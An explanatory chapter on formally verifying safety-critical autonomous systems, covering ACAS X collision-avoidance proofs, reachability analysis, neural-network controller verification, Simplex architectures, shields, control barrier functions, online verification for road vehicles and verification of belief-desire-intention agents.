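ACAS X, developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises pilots on how to avoid near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Its advisories concern only vertical speed, for example "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It chooses each advisory using a table of scores that its designers computed from a Markov decision process. The table defines 29,212,664 regions in a five-dimensional state space, which is too many for a direct proof about the hybrid system.

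In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) worked out a *safe region* for each advisory, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory can't have a near collision. They then checked whether the advisory table issued each advisory only inside its safe region.

In the basic model, the intruder flies in a straight line at constant velocity. The pilot who receives the advisory accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravitational acceleration or more until the aircraft reaches the advised rate. (Later versions add a delay before the pilot reacts.) If the advice is to climb, the weakest compliant response traces a parabola followed by a straight line, and all other compliant paths lie above it. The intruder is therefore safe if it always stays below or to the side of the collision zone around an aircraft on this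 lowest path. KeYmaera X checked the proof that this condition covers every compliant path.

The safe region had to be written in two ways. A formula that refers to every future moment made the proof easier, but a computer needed plain inequalities to check the table quickly. A further proof showed that the two were equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses this pair as a test case for transferring a safety proof from one version of a model to another.

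The table stores scores for 648 billion states, and checking them took about eight days on 480 processor cores. The team counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the safety condition but another advisory would have met it. About 15 billion of the 196 billion states with no earlier advisory in force were counterexamples.

Many of these counterexamples were not real dangers, because ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory to avoid disturbing pilots unnecessarily and strengthens it later if needed. The team therefore proved a weaker condition, requiring only that a later advisory can still prevent the near collision. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration. Not all of these are dangerous either, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary.

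In one of the original counterexamples, the advice causes a near collision. The aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 200 feet per second, so they will pass in 20 seconds. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute, while the other aircraft is climbing at 1,980. If both continue, the intruder descends 500 feet, the other aircraft climbs 660, and they pass 560 feet apart. But the table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who levels off at the minimum acceleration climbs only about 70 feet and passes roughly 30 feet below the intruder, unless a later advisory prevents this. ACAS X's developers had found the same behaviour in simulations and were already correcting it.

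Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test, not a verification, of ACAS X. The real system interpolates between the stored states, where they offer no guarantee, and doesn't know the exact positions of the aircraft. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a method that derives the explicit safe region automatically.

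Real intruders may also change course. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, therefore model the encounter as a game in which both pilots make their own choices. They proved that, under stated conditions, the aircraft with ACAS X always has some manoeuvre that avoids a collision, whatever the intruder does. The intruder's acceleration has to stay within a limit, because an aircraft can't reliably escape from a more agile one. The guarantee is also weaker than in the 2016 model, where every compliant response is safe, because the pilot has to choose a suitable one.

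### Enclosing every trajectory

Engineers can avoid the search for an invariant by computing a *reachable set*. They give a tool a set of starting states, such as a range for each variable, and it repeats two steps:

1. Compute a set that is certain to contain every trajectory from the current set over the next short time step.
2. Check whether this set overlaps the unsafe states. If not, use the states at the end of the step as the new starting set.

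Many tools do the first step with *Taylor models*, which combine a polynomial approximation of the motion with an interval that bounds the error. Each tool can store only certain shapes, so the set it computes is usually larger than the true one. The excess then becomes part of the next starting set and grows.

A weight on a spring shows how fast this can happen. If its position and speed are plotted against each other in suitable units, its state moves in a circle. Suppose the starting set is a square and the tool can store only upright boxes. After an eighth of an oscillation, the true set is a square standing on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original. If the tool starts each step from the previous box, then after a full oscillation the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide as the original, even though the true set is back where it began. Shorter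 steps make this worse because the tool draws more boxes, and as the steps shrink, the factor approaches e^(2π) ≈ 535. Better tools use shapes that can tilt or bend, or they split the starting set into smaller pieces.

If the enclosure never overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe for the whole starting set up to the time limit. An overlap may be a false alarm caused only by the enclosure's excess. For instance, with the simplified braking model from earlier, the analysis reports a possible collision for a vehicle that starts to brake 15 metres from an obstacle, although it needs only 10 metres to stop. To show that the danger is real, the tool has to find an actual trajectory that breaks the requirement. If it can't, the result is "unknown".

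A barrier certificate also encloses the reachable states, because the set where its barrier function is at most zero contains all of them (*Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems*, 2013). This enclosure has no time limit and doesn't grow, so a certificate is worth looking for even when a tool could compute the reachable set step by step.

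### Neural networks as controllers

A person can read the braking controller's rule and reason about it, but a neural network's rule is spread over hundreds or thousands of learned numbers. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes checking a trained network on its own from checking the system it controls. To check the whole system, an engineer has to trace how the network's commands change the vehicle's motion and how that motion feeds back into the network.

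Typically, the network reads the state at regular intervals and issues a command, such as an acceleration, that applies until the next reading. For each interval, a verification tool bounds the commands the network could issue for any state in the current set. It then computes the states the vehicle could reach under those commands and uses them as the network's next set of inputs.

The tool can bound the commands by enclosing each neuron's output between two straight lines. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, computes a weighted sum z and outputs max(0, z). If z is between −1 and 1, the output is at least z and at most (z + 1)/2. Combining these lines through the whole network gives upper and lower bounds on the command as functions of the state.

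If a tool ignored that dependence and kept only the highest and lowest command, its analysis would have to include a vehicle that is close to an obstacle but brakes as gently as a distant one. CROWN-Reach avoids this by combining the linear bounds with Taylor models of the motion.

An annual competition called ARCH-COMP shows what such tools can do. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools performed on 12 problems. These are some of the results:

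| System | State variables | Hidden layers and neurons | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 | 5 s | Four tools proved it safe, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Simple car driving to a target | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | 10 s | Three tools proved that it arrives, in 7 to 11 s |
| Drone climbing to a set height | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach could not |
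| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Two tools proved it, in 135 and 412 s |
| The same robot, robust training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | No tool proved it |

These proofs cover far less than the braking proof. In the cruise-control problem, the car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s and the car ahead at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and the result holds for five seconds after the car ahead begins to slow down. Covering all motorway speeds would take many such runs. Splitting the starting set also takes a lot of computation when there are many variables, and CROWN-Reach had to divide the drone's starting set into 1,024 parts.

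In the docking problem, the spacecraft must obey a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. The simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's enclosure of the possible states grew too large to be useful. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers halved the range of starting velocities. These results give no sign that the controller is unsafe, but they don't prove that it is safe for the full range of starting velocities.

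Engineers can make a network easier to verify by training it on whole sets of states rather than individual states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the robot's standard controller, trained on individual states, and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one, trained on sets.

The competition also includes a version of ACAS X in which nine small networks supply the scores for the advisories. The intruder starts about 130 feet below an aircraft that is descending towards it, and the vertical distance between them must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. If the pilot always responds with medium acceleration, the tools prove this for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and find violations at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder, the requirement holds only at 19.5 feet per second. The aircraft are still at least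 15 seconds from meeting horizontally when the violations occur, so these are not near collisions. The proofs do not cover a pilot who varies the response.

Small differences between models can reverse a result. Three tools proved that a network that updates its command every 0.05 seconds brings a pendulum into the required range in time. The fourth, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously, and found that the same network violates the requirement under that model.

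The 2025 competition used the same 12 problems, and the results hardly changed in 2026. The main improvement was in speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. None of the networks has more than 1,000 neurons or 12 inputs, so they are tiny compared with networks that process camera images.

Barrier certificates could remove the time limit. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) uses them to certify trained controllers, but someone still has to find a certificate that fits the network. If a network is too large to verify, engineers can instead verify a simple guard, such as the 30-metre rule, and let it override the network while the vehicle is running.

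## How can the model hold the running system within safe states?

To override an unverified controller, such as a neural network, engineers usually add a small verified program that predicts which states each proposed action could lead to. If any of those states is unacceptable, the program substitutes a safe action. The safety proof then has to cover only this program and its model of the vehicle.

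Suppose a vehicle with the braking guard from the previous section travels at 15 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and has a decision cycle of half a second. It covers 7.5 metres per cycle and needs 22.5 metres to stop, so the guard lets the planner drive on only if the gap is at least 30 metres. At 32 metres, the planner keeps control. Half a second later the gap is 24.5 metres, so the guard overrides the planner and brakes. The vehicle stops with 2 metres left, even if the planner commands full speed throughout.

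### A simple controller in reserve

The *Simplex architecture* is the classic form of this arrangement. Lui Sha set it out in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Engineers first used it to try out new control software on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

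*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose an engineer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program may rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A quick check then shows whether the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts them instead. The output is therefore always correct, even if a person does the sorting in place of the fast program.

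A computer often can't check a steering command in this way, because no simple test shows whether the command is correct. Sha instead checks the state that the command would lead to. The simple controller has a *recoverable region*, the set of states from which it can keep the system safe. The decision module rejects a command if it could take the system out of that region before the next decision, and otherwise accepts it, even though it may be incorrect. For the braking vehicle, the recoverable region consists of the states with d ≥ v²/(2b), and the 30-metre rule checks that the vehicle will still be in it half a second later. For systems without such a simple formula, *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) uses barrier certificates to find the region.

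Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the secondary one can stabilise. Sha also sets requirements for the computer itself: the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller, and the simple controller must always run on time and work despite the faults the designers have considered. The first requirement matters because a proof about braking no longer holds if the planner can overwrite the guard's memory.

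The decision module also has to decide when to return control to the planner. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows this once the system is safe and stable again. Reusing the 30-metre rule for this decision gives a rough ride. As the vehicle brakes from 24.5 metres, its spare distance stays at 2 metres while its speed falls. At 2.5 m/s, half a second of driving uses only 1.25 metres, so the planner regains control under the rule. Half a second later, the rule triggers full braking again. In other systems, such switching can cause instability even though each controller is stable on its own. A common remedy is to require a larger margin for returning control to the planner than for leaving it in control.

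### Removing the states with no way out

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes a Simplex switch, which replaces the controller, from a *shield*, which leaves it in charge but blocks individual actions. Suppose the gap is 32 metres and the planner commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², which would require a gap of 33.4 metres. A Simplex switch would hand over to the braking controller, while a shield would block the acceleration but still let the planner hold its speed.

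Software can compute a shield for any finite model. Let W be the set of states from which the system can stay safe. The software begins with every state that isn't hazardous and shrinks the set:

1. For each state in W, look for an action whose possible next states are all in W.
2. Remove the states that have no such action.
3. Repeat until a round removes nothing.

The shield then allows an action only if every state it could lead to is in W. Every state left in W has at least one such action, so the shield always allows at least one.

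Suppose, for example, that a drone has b units of battery charge and is d steps from its base. In each time step it flies one step out, hovers or flies one step back, using one unit of charge. At the base it can also stay landed without using any. The hazardous states are those with an empty battery away from the base. The first round removes the states with one unit left and two or more steps to go, because every action from them leads to a hazardous state. The second removes those with two units left and three or more steps to go, and so on. The states that remain are those with b ≥ d.

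At b = 5 and d = 4, the shield therefore gives these verdicts:

| Action | Next state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fly further out | b = 4, d = 5 | Blocked |
| Hover | b = 4, d = 4 | Allowed |
| Return | b = 4, d = 3 | Allowed |

If the drone hovers, its only allowed action after that is to return. A guard that checked only whether the next step would empty the battery would have let the drone fly out, and even if the drone had then turned round at once, it would have come down one step short of the base.

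Nondeterminism turns the calculation into a game against the environment, so a state is safe only if the drone can get home under the worst conditions the model allows. If wind can raise the energy used by any step from one unit to two, the safe set shrinks to b ≥ 2d. A drone that turns back at distance 4 with 8 units left will land with 4 unused on a calm day.

### From the first shields to risk limits

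*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies shields to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent needs protection most during training, when it tries actions whose effects it doesn't know. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. In the second case, the shield has to stay in place after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid the unsafe action if it receives the reward for the substitute.

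The tests used robots in small grid worlds, a simulated car driving round a block, a water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. The car's shield took two seconds to compute and used only information about which walls were less than 60 pixels away. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents learned faster in most tests, but in Seaquest the shield did not affect the score. The problems were small, and in the grid worlds the shield used an exact model of the surroundings.

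The main drawback of shielding is that somebody has to supply a model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces this work for grid worlds by generating a PRISM model automatically from the simulated environment. When outcomes are random, as on a slippery cliff, there may be no entirely safe action, so its shield uses a threshold for the probability of falling into the lava.

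Such a threshold may not limit the total risk. The degraded vehicle from the section on time, motion and chance could stop at once, with a total risk of 0.011, or drive on slowly. If it drives on for one step and then stops, the risk is 0.006 + 0.694 × 0.011 ≈ 0.0136. A shield that compares this figure with a threshold of 0.015 allows the vehicle to drive on. At the next step, the shield repeats the calculation and allows the vehicle to drive on again. A vehicle that always drives on has a total risk of 0.0196, although the shield allowed every step. To limit the risk over the whole trip, the shield must also track the risk already taken.

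Evidence from real machines is still scarce. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025, including work on shields, and found that limited real-world validation and poor scaling to large models were persistent problems.

### Correcting a command as little as possible

For continuous motion, the counterpart of a shield is a *control barrier function*. It is a function h that is zero or positive in the safe states, so its sign is opposite to that of the barrier certificates in the previous section. A certificate applies to a controller that is already fixed. A control barrier function leaves the command u open and requires that, in every safe state x, some available command satisfies

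ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x)

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, near it only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. If the inequality always holds, h is at least h(0)e^(−γt) after time t and so never becomes negative.

The controller proposes a command u_p, and a *safety filter* finds the closest command that satisfies the inequality. For motion of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, it solves this problem at each step:

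minimise ‖u − u_p‖²
subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γ h(x), with u within the limits of the motors and brakes.

This is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly, because the constraint is linear in u.

For the braking vehicle, let u be the acceleration and h = d − v²/(2b), the spare distance. Then ḣ = −v − vu/b, and the inequality becomes

u ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

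With γ = 2 per second and a speed of 15 m/s, the filter produces these limits:

| Gap | Spare distance h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 32 m | 9.5 m | 1.33 m/s² |
| 30 m | 7.5 m | 0 |
| 24.5 m | 2 m | −3.67 m/s² |
| 22.5 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

The vehicle may maintain its speed until the distance falls to 30 metres, as under the original guard. Below that, the filter requires gentle braking at first and full braking only when no spare distance is left. Passengers would prefer this to the guard's sudden full braking.

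The inequality assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously. If the vehicle accelerates at the permitted 1.33 m/s² from a gap of 32 metres and can't react for half a second, the remaining gap is about 20 centimetres shorter than the distance it needs to stop. A filter that runs at intervals therefore needs a margin to cover the vehicle's motion between corrections.

### Checking every plan on the road

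Unlike the obstacle in these examples, other road users move, and nobody can compute a safe set in advance for every arrangement of traffic. The car can instead check each plan as it drives. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, did this in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University by computing whether the space the car might occupy could overlap the space other road users might occupy.

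Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, turned the check into a complete safety layer. In each planning cycle it works as follows:

1. The ordinary planner proposes a path and speed, usually assuming that other road users will do what is most likely.
2. The safety layer computes the area each road user could occupy at each moment if they may do anything physically possible and legal.
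3. It finds the last point on the proposed path from which the car can certainly still escape.
4. From that point it plans a fail-safe trajectory, which avoids all the predicted areas and ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
5. If this succeeds, the car may follow the proposed path as far as that point. If it fails, the car continues with the plan it verified in the previous cycle, including its fail-safe ending.

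The safety proof is an induction over the cycles. The car starts at a standstill and can stay there. In each later cycle, it either has a new verified plan or can continue with the old one, so it always has a safe plan to follow. Like Simplex, the method keeps a safe alternative in reserve, but it creates a new one for each situation.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the resulting guarantee *legal safety*, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. They replayed critical situations recorded in city traffic, and the simulated car executed only safe trajectories, even when its planner ignored other road users.

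Pek and Althoff also made 127 test drives with a BMW 7 Series, and the car remained safe in all of them. In one, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and made the car swerve from side to side, and the safety layer stopped it in front of a foam dummy. In another, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. The drives show that a real car can follow the emergency manoeuvres, but they provide less evidence about how well it perceives real traffic. In the three drives reported in detail, each check took 13 to 26 milliseconds.

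To find out how often the layer would intervene in ordinary traffic, they recorded four drives by a human on a 17-kilometre route near Munich and ran the checks afterwards. In the drive with the most interventions, the layer rejected 101 of 6,157 situations, or 1.64%. They examined each rejection by hand and judged 47 justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the vehicle in front. Of the other 54, 33 arose because the software lacked the right-of-way rules, 14 came from failures of the optimisation software, and 7 occurred when a single vehicle left the mapped area. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

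These figures suggest that the layer would seldom disturb a competent driver. They don't show how an automated car would behave after an intervention, because the human drove on regardless. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, John McDermid of the University of York noted that in one figure in the 2020 paper, the car is on a fail-safe path more than half the time. The two results are compatible because the 2020 study chose critical situations, but a safety layer has to be tolerable in those situations too.

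Later work has built the same check into other kinds of planner. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a system that selects among separate driving behaviours, each of which has to supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its plan. *SanDRA* (2025) puts reachability checks around a large language model that makes driving decisions, and computes fail-safe solutions in parallel. (A later section deals with the different problem of blocking the tool calls of LLM agents.)

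### The cost of caution

Stopping a vehicle is riskier than stopping a program, which usually causes little more than delay, because the vehicle weighs a tonne or more and is moving in traffic. Benjamin Heydecker of University College London pointed out that the 2020 method leads to low speeds and stop-go driving. In one of the method's examples, the car goes around a pedestrian on the pavement in case they step into the road. McDermid warned that frequent slowing could be unsafe and a nuisance to others. Harold Thimbleby of Swansea University objected that the method treats a stationary car as safe, even though a stationary car on a motorway often isn't.

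Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, reports more favourable results from user studies with an adaptive cruise control, in which the safety layer made passengers feel significantly safer and more comfortable. But following another car is much easier than negotiating a crowded junction.

The tools that compute a recoverable region usually underestimate it, so the simple controller sometimes takes over in states that are safe even according to the model. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, reduce this problem with proofs on demand. When the complex controller is about to take the system out of the known region, the computer tries to prove that the simple controller could still recover from the new state. If the proof succeeds, the new state and those reachable from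 it are added to the region, and later visits need no new proof.

They tried this in simulation on models of two Formula 1 circuits, with a simple controller that steers the car to the centre of the track and stops it. They started one set of tests with no recoverable region at all and ran the car for 15,000 control cycles, or 7.5 laps:

| Size of the neighbourhood each proof tries to cover | Extensions of the region | Interventions by the simple controller |
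|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2,945 | 123 |
| 0.5 | 1,329 | 142 |
| 0.75 | 1,133 | 189 |
| 1.0 | 803 | 268 |

Trying to prove more at once saves computation, but more of the proofs fail, so the simple controller intervenes more often. A check takes about 10 milliseconds without a new proof, but a new proof can take most of a second, which is a long time for a racing car. If the computer is too slow, the simple controller can take over while the proof runs in the background. The simulated car could change speed instantly, so these figures are weak evidence of how a real one would perform.

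A larger region doesn't help if the complex controller keeps driving the system to its edge. In the same study, a water-tank controller that always pumped at a high rate alternated rapidly with the simple controller while the tanks were nearly full. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), safety filters can chatter in a similar way. Reachability checks are also computationally demanding for small computers, so the paper favours Simplex for them. When computing time varies with the traffic, Gruber and Althoff's method in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* first produces a quick, cautious result and then refines it for as long as time allows.

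### When no action is safe

A shield can always find a safe action if the system starts in the safe set and the model is correct. In the braking example, full braking always satisfies the barrier inequality as long as h isn't negative. But if the vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and a truck pulls out 19.5 metres ahead, the spare distance drops to −3 metres. The inequality then requires braking at 7 m/s², and the brakes can deliver only 5, so the quadratic program has no solution. A filter that only reports an error would leave the vehicle without a command when it needs to brake hard.

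Engineers usually let the program violate the inequality at a high penalty, so that it still returns the least bad command. For the vehicle, this is full braking, which reduces the impact speed to about 5.5 m/s. Disturbances smaller than the truck can also leave the program without a solution. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) warns that an earlier online method may have no solution at run time if the system strays from its planned path.

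If the system does something that the model excludes, Alshiekh and colleagues' shield treats the game as won and allows every action from then on. This is consistent with the shield's guarantee, which covers only environments that match the model. But a drone would lose its protection as soon as its battery drained twice as fast as the model allows. An engineer can avoid this by making the system retreat when it detects a mismatch. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) does something similar. It monitors uncertainty and can switch to a robust backup controller in response, or when the system approaches the edge of its region.

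Sometimes a system can meet either of two requirements but not both. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a water tank that holds 100 litres and fills at up to 2 litres per second. The tank must not overflow, and the inflow must stay on or off for at least three seconds at a time to protect the valve. If the valve opens at 95 litres and nothing flows out, the tank can overflow within three seconds unless the valve closes too early. If each rule had its own shield, one would then require the valve to close while the other required it to stay open. A single shield computed from both rules prevents this conflict by never opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

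This works only for conflicts that the system can foresee and avoid. It may not help when a car has to brake hard for a child while a truck follows too closely behind. Ron Chrisley of the University of Sussex raised a related case, in which a car could prevent a serious collision by a harmless breach of the Highway Code. He understood the 2020 method to allow only legal trajectories, which would rule out that breach. Software can enforce a ranking of such rules, but the designers have to choose it.

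### Other agents and late warnings

Systems that are each safe on their own can endanger one another. Suppose two drones with b = d = 4 share a landing pad that takes one drone at a time and needs one step to clear. Each drone satisfies its own shield, but both arrive with empty batteries and only one can land. A joint shield would prevent this, but state explosion limits how many drones it can cover.

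A solution that takes less computation is to agree on rules and give each system a shield that relies on them. If the second drone always gives way and keeps one extra unit of charge, so that b ≥ d + 1, each drone can use its own small shield. Pek and colleagues' method uses traffic law as the agreed rules, so critics attacked its assumption that other road users obey the law. Pek and Althoff reply that their prediction can adjust to a road user who has started to misbehave, but by then the car may no longer have a safe escape route.

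Assuming that every other agent will act in the worst possible way gives stronger protection. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* makes this assumption in a grid world where an adversary tries to catch the agent, and its shield means the agent doesn't have to learn evasion by trial and error. On a public road, however, a car that assumed every oncoming driver might swerve into it could hardly move. Heydecker suggested that automated vehicles cooperate by communicating with each other, which the 2020 method left out.

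All these safeguards depend on sensor data. If the braking vehicle detects an obstacle 0.3 seconds late at 15 m/s, it has already travelled 4.5 metres, so the guard must require 34.5 metres instead of 30. Extra distance can therefore compensate for a delay with a known maximum, but no margin can allow for an obstacle that the sensors miss altogether. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view. McDermid noted that the planner and the safety check would probably share sensors to save money, in which case the same false reading could cause errors in both.

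*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception, where the learned and the verifiable parts cooperate. Another approach is predictive monitoring, which uses a model of the system to recognise that a violation is coming. An ordinary monitor reports a violation only once it appears in the observed trace, which is too late for a collision. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes that large language models could suggest what is likely to happen next, for instance that a car will probably brake after a pedestrian appears near a crossing. Formal monitors would still make the decisions and would discard suggestions they can't verify. The proposal has not yet been tested experimentally, and Ferrando concedes that language models may be too slow for driving.

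## How are the decisions of programmed agents verified?

A shield or a Simplex switch treats the planner as a black box and corrects its commands while the system runs. If the planner is an agent programmed with explicit rules, engineers can also check those rules beforehand. They could try to prove that the agent's decisions keep the world safe, which requires a model of the world. Or they could prove that the agent never chooses an option it believes to be dangerous, which requires only the agent's program and a list of the information it can receive.

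Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, argue for proving properties of an agent's choices, because nobody can model the real world exactly enough to be certain what an action will do. They also point out that regulators certifying an aircraft usually assume that a well-informed pilot will try to keep it safe. Engineers can inspect a programmed agent's intentions, which they can't do with a pilot's.

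Such a proof shows whether an agent knew of a danger and went ahead or was misinformed. This distinction helps more with assigning blame than with preventing injuries. Cruise's software might have passed such a check, because it responded as designed to a collision it had misclassified. Fisher and his co-authors leave the accuracy of the agent's beliefs to a separate analysis.

### Beliefs, goals and intentions

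The check requires a program whose reasons can be inspected, which rules out most neural networks. *Belief-desire-intention* agents meet this condition. Their beliefs are the information, possibly wrong, that they hold about themselves and their surroundings. Their desires are long-term goals, and their intentions are the goals they are currently pursuing.

The programmer supplies plans, each with a trigger, a guard and a list of steps. For example, a car may have a plan for joining a convoy, with the goal of joining as its trigger. The guard requires the car to believe that the convoy's leader has agreed and that the car hasn't yet changed lane. The steps are to give the driver manual control, start the lane change and wait until the car believes the change is complete. Because the beliefs, goals and unfinished steps are stored explicitly, software can list the agent's states.

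An operator can use the same record to question the agent. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a rover for nuclear waste stores that can explain why it changed its route. An inspector could also ask why it can't go to a certain point. The rover would try out the instruction without moving and report which rule stopped it.

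### Checking the program against every input

The method of Fisher and colleagues works as follows:

1. Separate the deciding agent from the continuous control. In an unmanned aircraft, the autopilot flies to a destination, and the agent chooses the destination and responds to faults.
2. List the agent's inputs. These are usually yes-or-no alerts, such as "an object is approaching", because the agent rarely needs exact sensor readings.
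3. Let the environment supply any combination of inputs at any time, and check every run of the agent that could result.
4. Add facts about the sensors and the control system, which engineers have established by other means, to draw conclusions about the whole system.

If engineers later learn more about the surroundings, they need to revise only the last step.

The checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), examines agents written in a language called Gwendolen. It descends from Java PathFinder, but it runs the agent's program directly in a modified virtual machine instead of translating it into SPIN's language, and it explores both outcomes of every random choice. This method, called *program model checking*, avoids the risk that a hand-made model of the agent differs from the code.

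The unrestricted environment also produces false alarms. In one example, a rescue robot keeps lifting rubble off a trapped person until its sensors report that the area is clear. The checker can't prove that the robot will ever believe the person is free, because in some runs the sensors never report a clear area. The team therefore assumed that whenever the robot sets out to free someone, it eventually believes the rubble is clear. The proof then succeeds, but someone has to justify the assumption for real rubble and real sensors.

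Other failed proofs expose real bugs. For example, a satellite's agent that received a new destination while returning to its path could try to fly to two places at once.

### One property and its limits

Suppose the requirement is "if the agent believes an object is on a collision course, it eventually commits to avoiding it". In temporal logic, with B for "the agent believes" and I for "the agent intends", this becomes

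□(B *collision_course* ⇒ ◇ I *avoid*).

Fisher and his co-authors verified a property of the same form for the satellite: whenever it believes it is off its path, it eventually intends to return.

An aircraft that satisfies the formula can still collide. Its sensors may miss the object, in which case the agent never forms the belief and satisfies the formula without acting. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so the agent may commit too late. The manoeuvre may also fail, for instance because the other aircraft turns the same way.

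Writing rules in this form can also reveal conflicts between them. The team formalised part of the British Rules of the Air for an unmanned aircraft:

□(B *objectIsApproaching* ⇒ B *direction(right)*)

□((B *changeHeading* ∧ B *nearAerodrome* ∧ ¬B *toldOtherwise*) ⇒ ¬B *direction(right)*)

The first formula covers aircraft that meet head-on, and the second requires an aircraft near an aerodrome to turn left unless it has other instructions. If an aircraft meets another head-on while turning near an aerodrome, the formulas contradict each other. They are compatible only if the agent stops believing *changeHeading*, which stands for a navigational turn, as soon as it has to avoid something.

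### A platoon checked in two parts

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to a platoon, a line of vehicles that automatically follow a human-driven leader about 5 metres apart. To join in the middle, a car asks the leader, which tells the vehicle that will be behind it to open a gap of about 17 metres. Once the leader agrees, the car's driver changes lane by hand. The car then takes control of its speed and, once it is within 20 metres of the vehicle in front, its steering. The vehicle behind then closes the gap.

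AJPF can't handle time limits and is too slow to check several vehicles at once. The team therefore used it on the program of a single following car, with simple automata supplying the messages and perceptions. One requirement was that a car never starts to change lane before it believes the leader has agreed. The check took around 12 hours.

One formula requires that if the car wants to join throughout and never believes the leader has agreed, it never changes lane. This covers only runs in which the agreement never arrives, so on its own it would permit a car to change lane first and receive the agreement afterwards. The unrestricted environment rules this out. If the program could change lane before the agreement in one run, the checker would also explore a run with the same beginning in which no agreement ever came, and that run would violate the formula.

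To check the timing, the team built timed automata by hand for a leader and three other vehicles. UPPAAL checked their properties in less than 3 seconds. It confirmed that the gap is always open before a car receives the agreement, that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds and that leaving takes 30 to 50. The durations in the paper, 15 to 25 seconds for a lane change and 5 to 15 each for adjusting a gap and for closing up, add up to only 30 to 70 seconds for joining and 20 to 40 for leaving. If adjusting a gap takes 15 to 25 seconds instead, the sums match both published intervals exactly, so the model probably used that figure.

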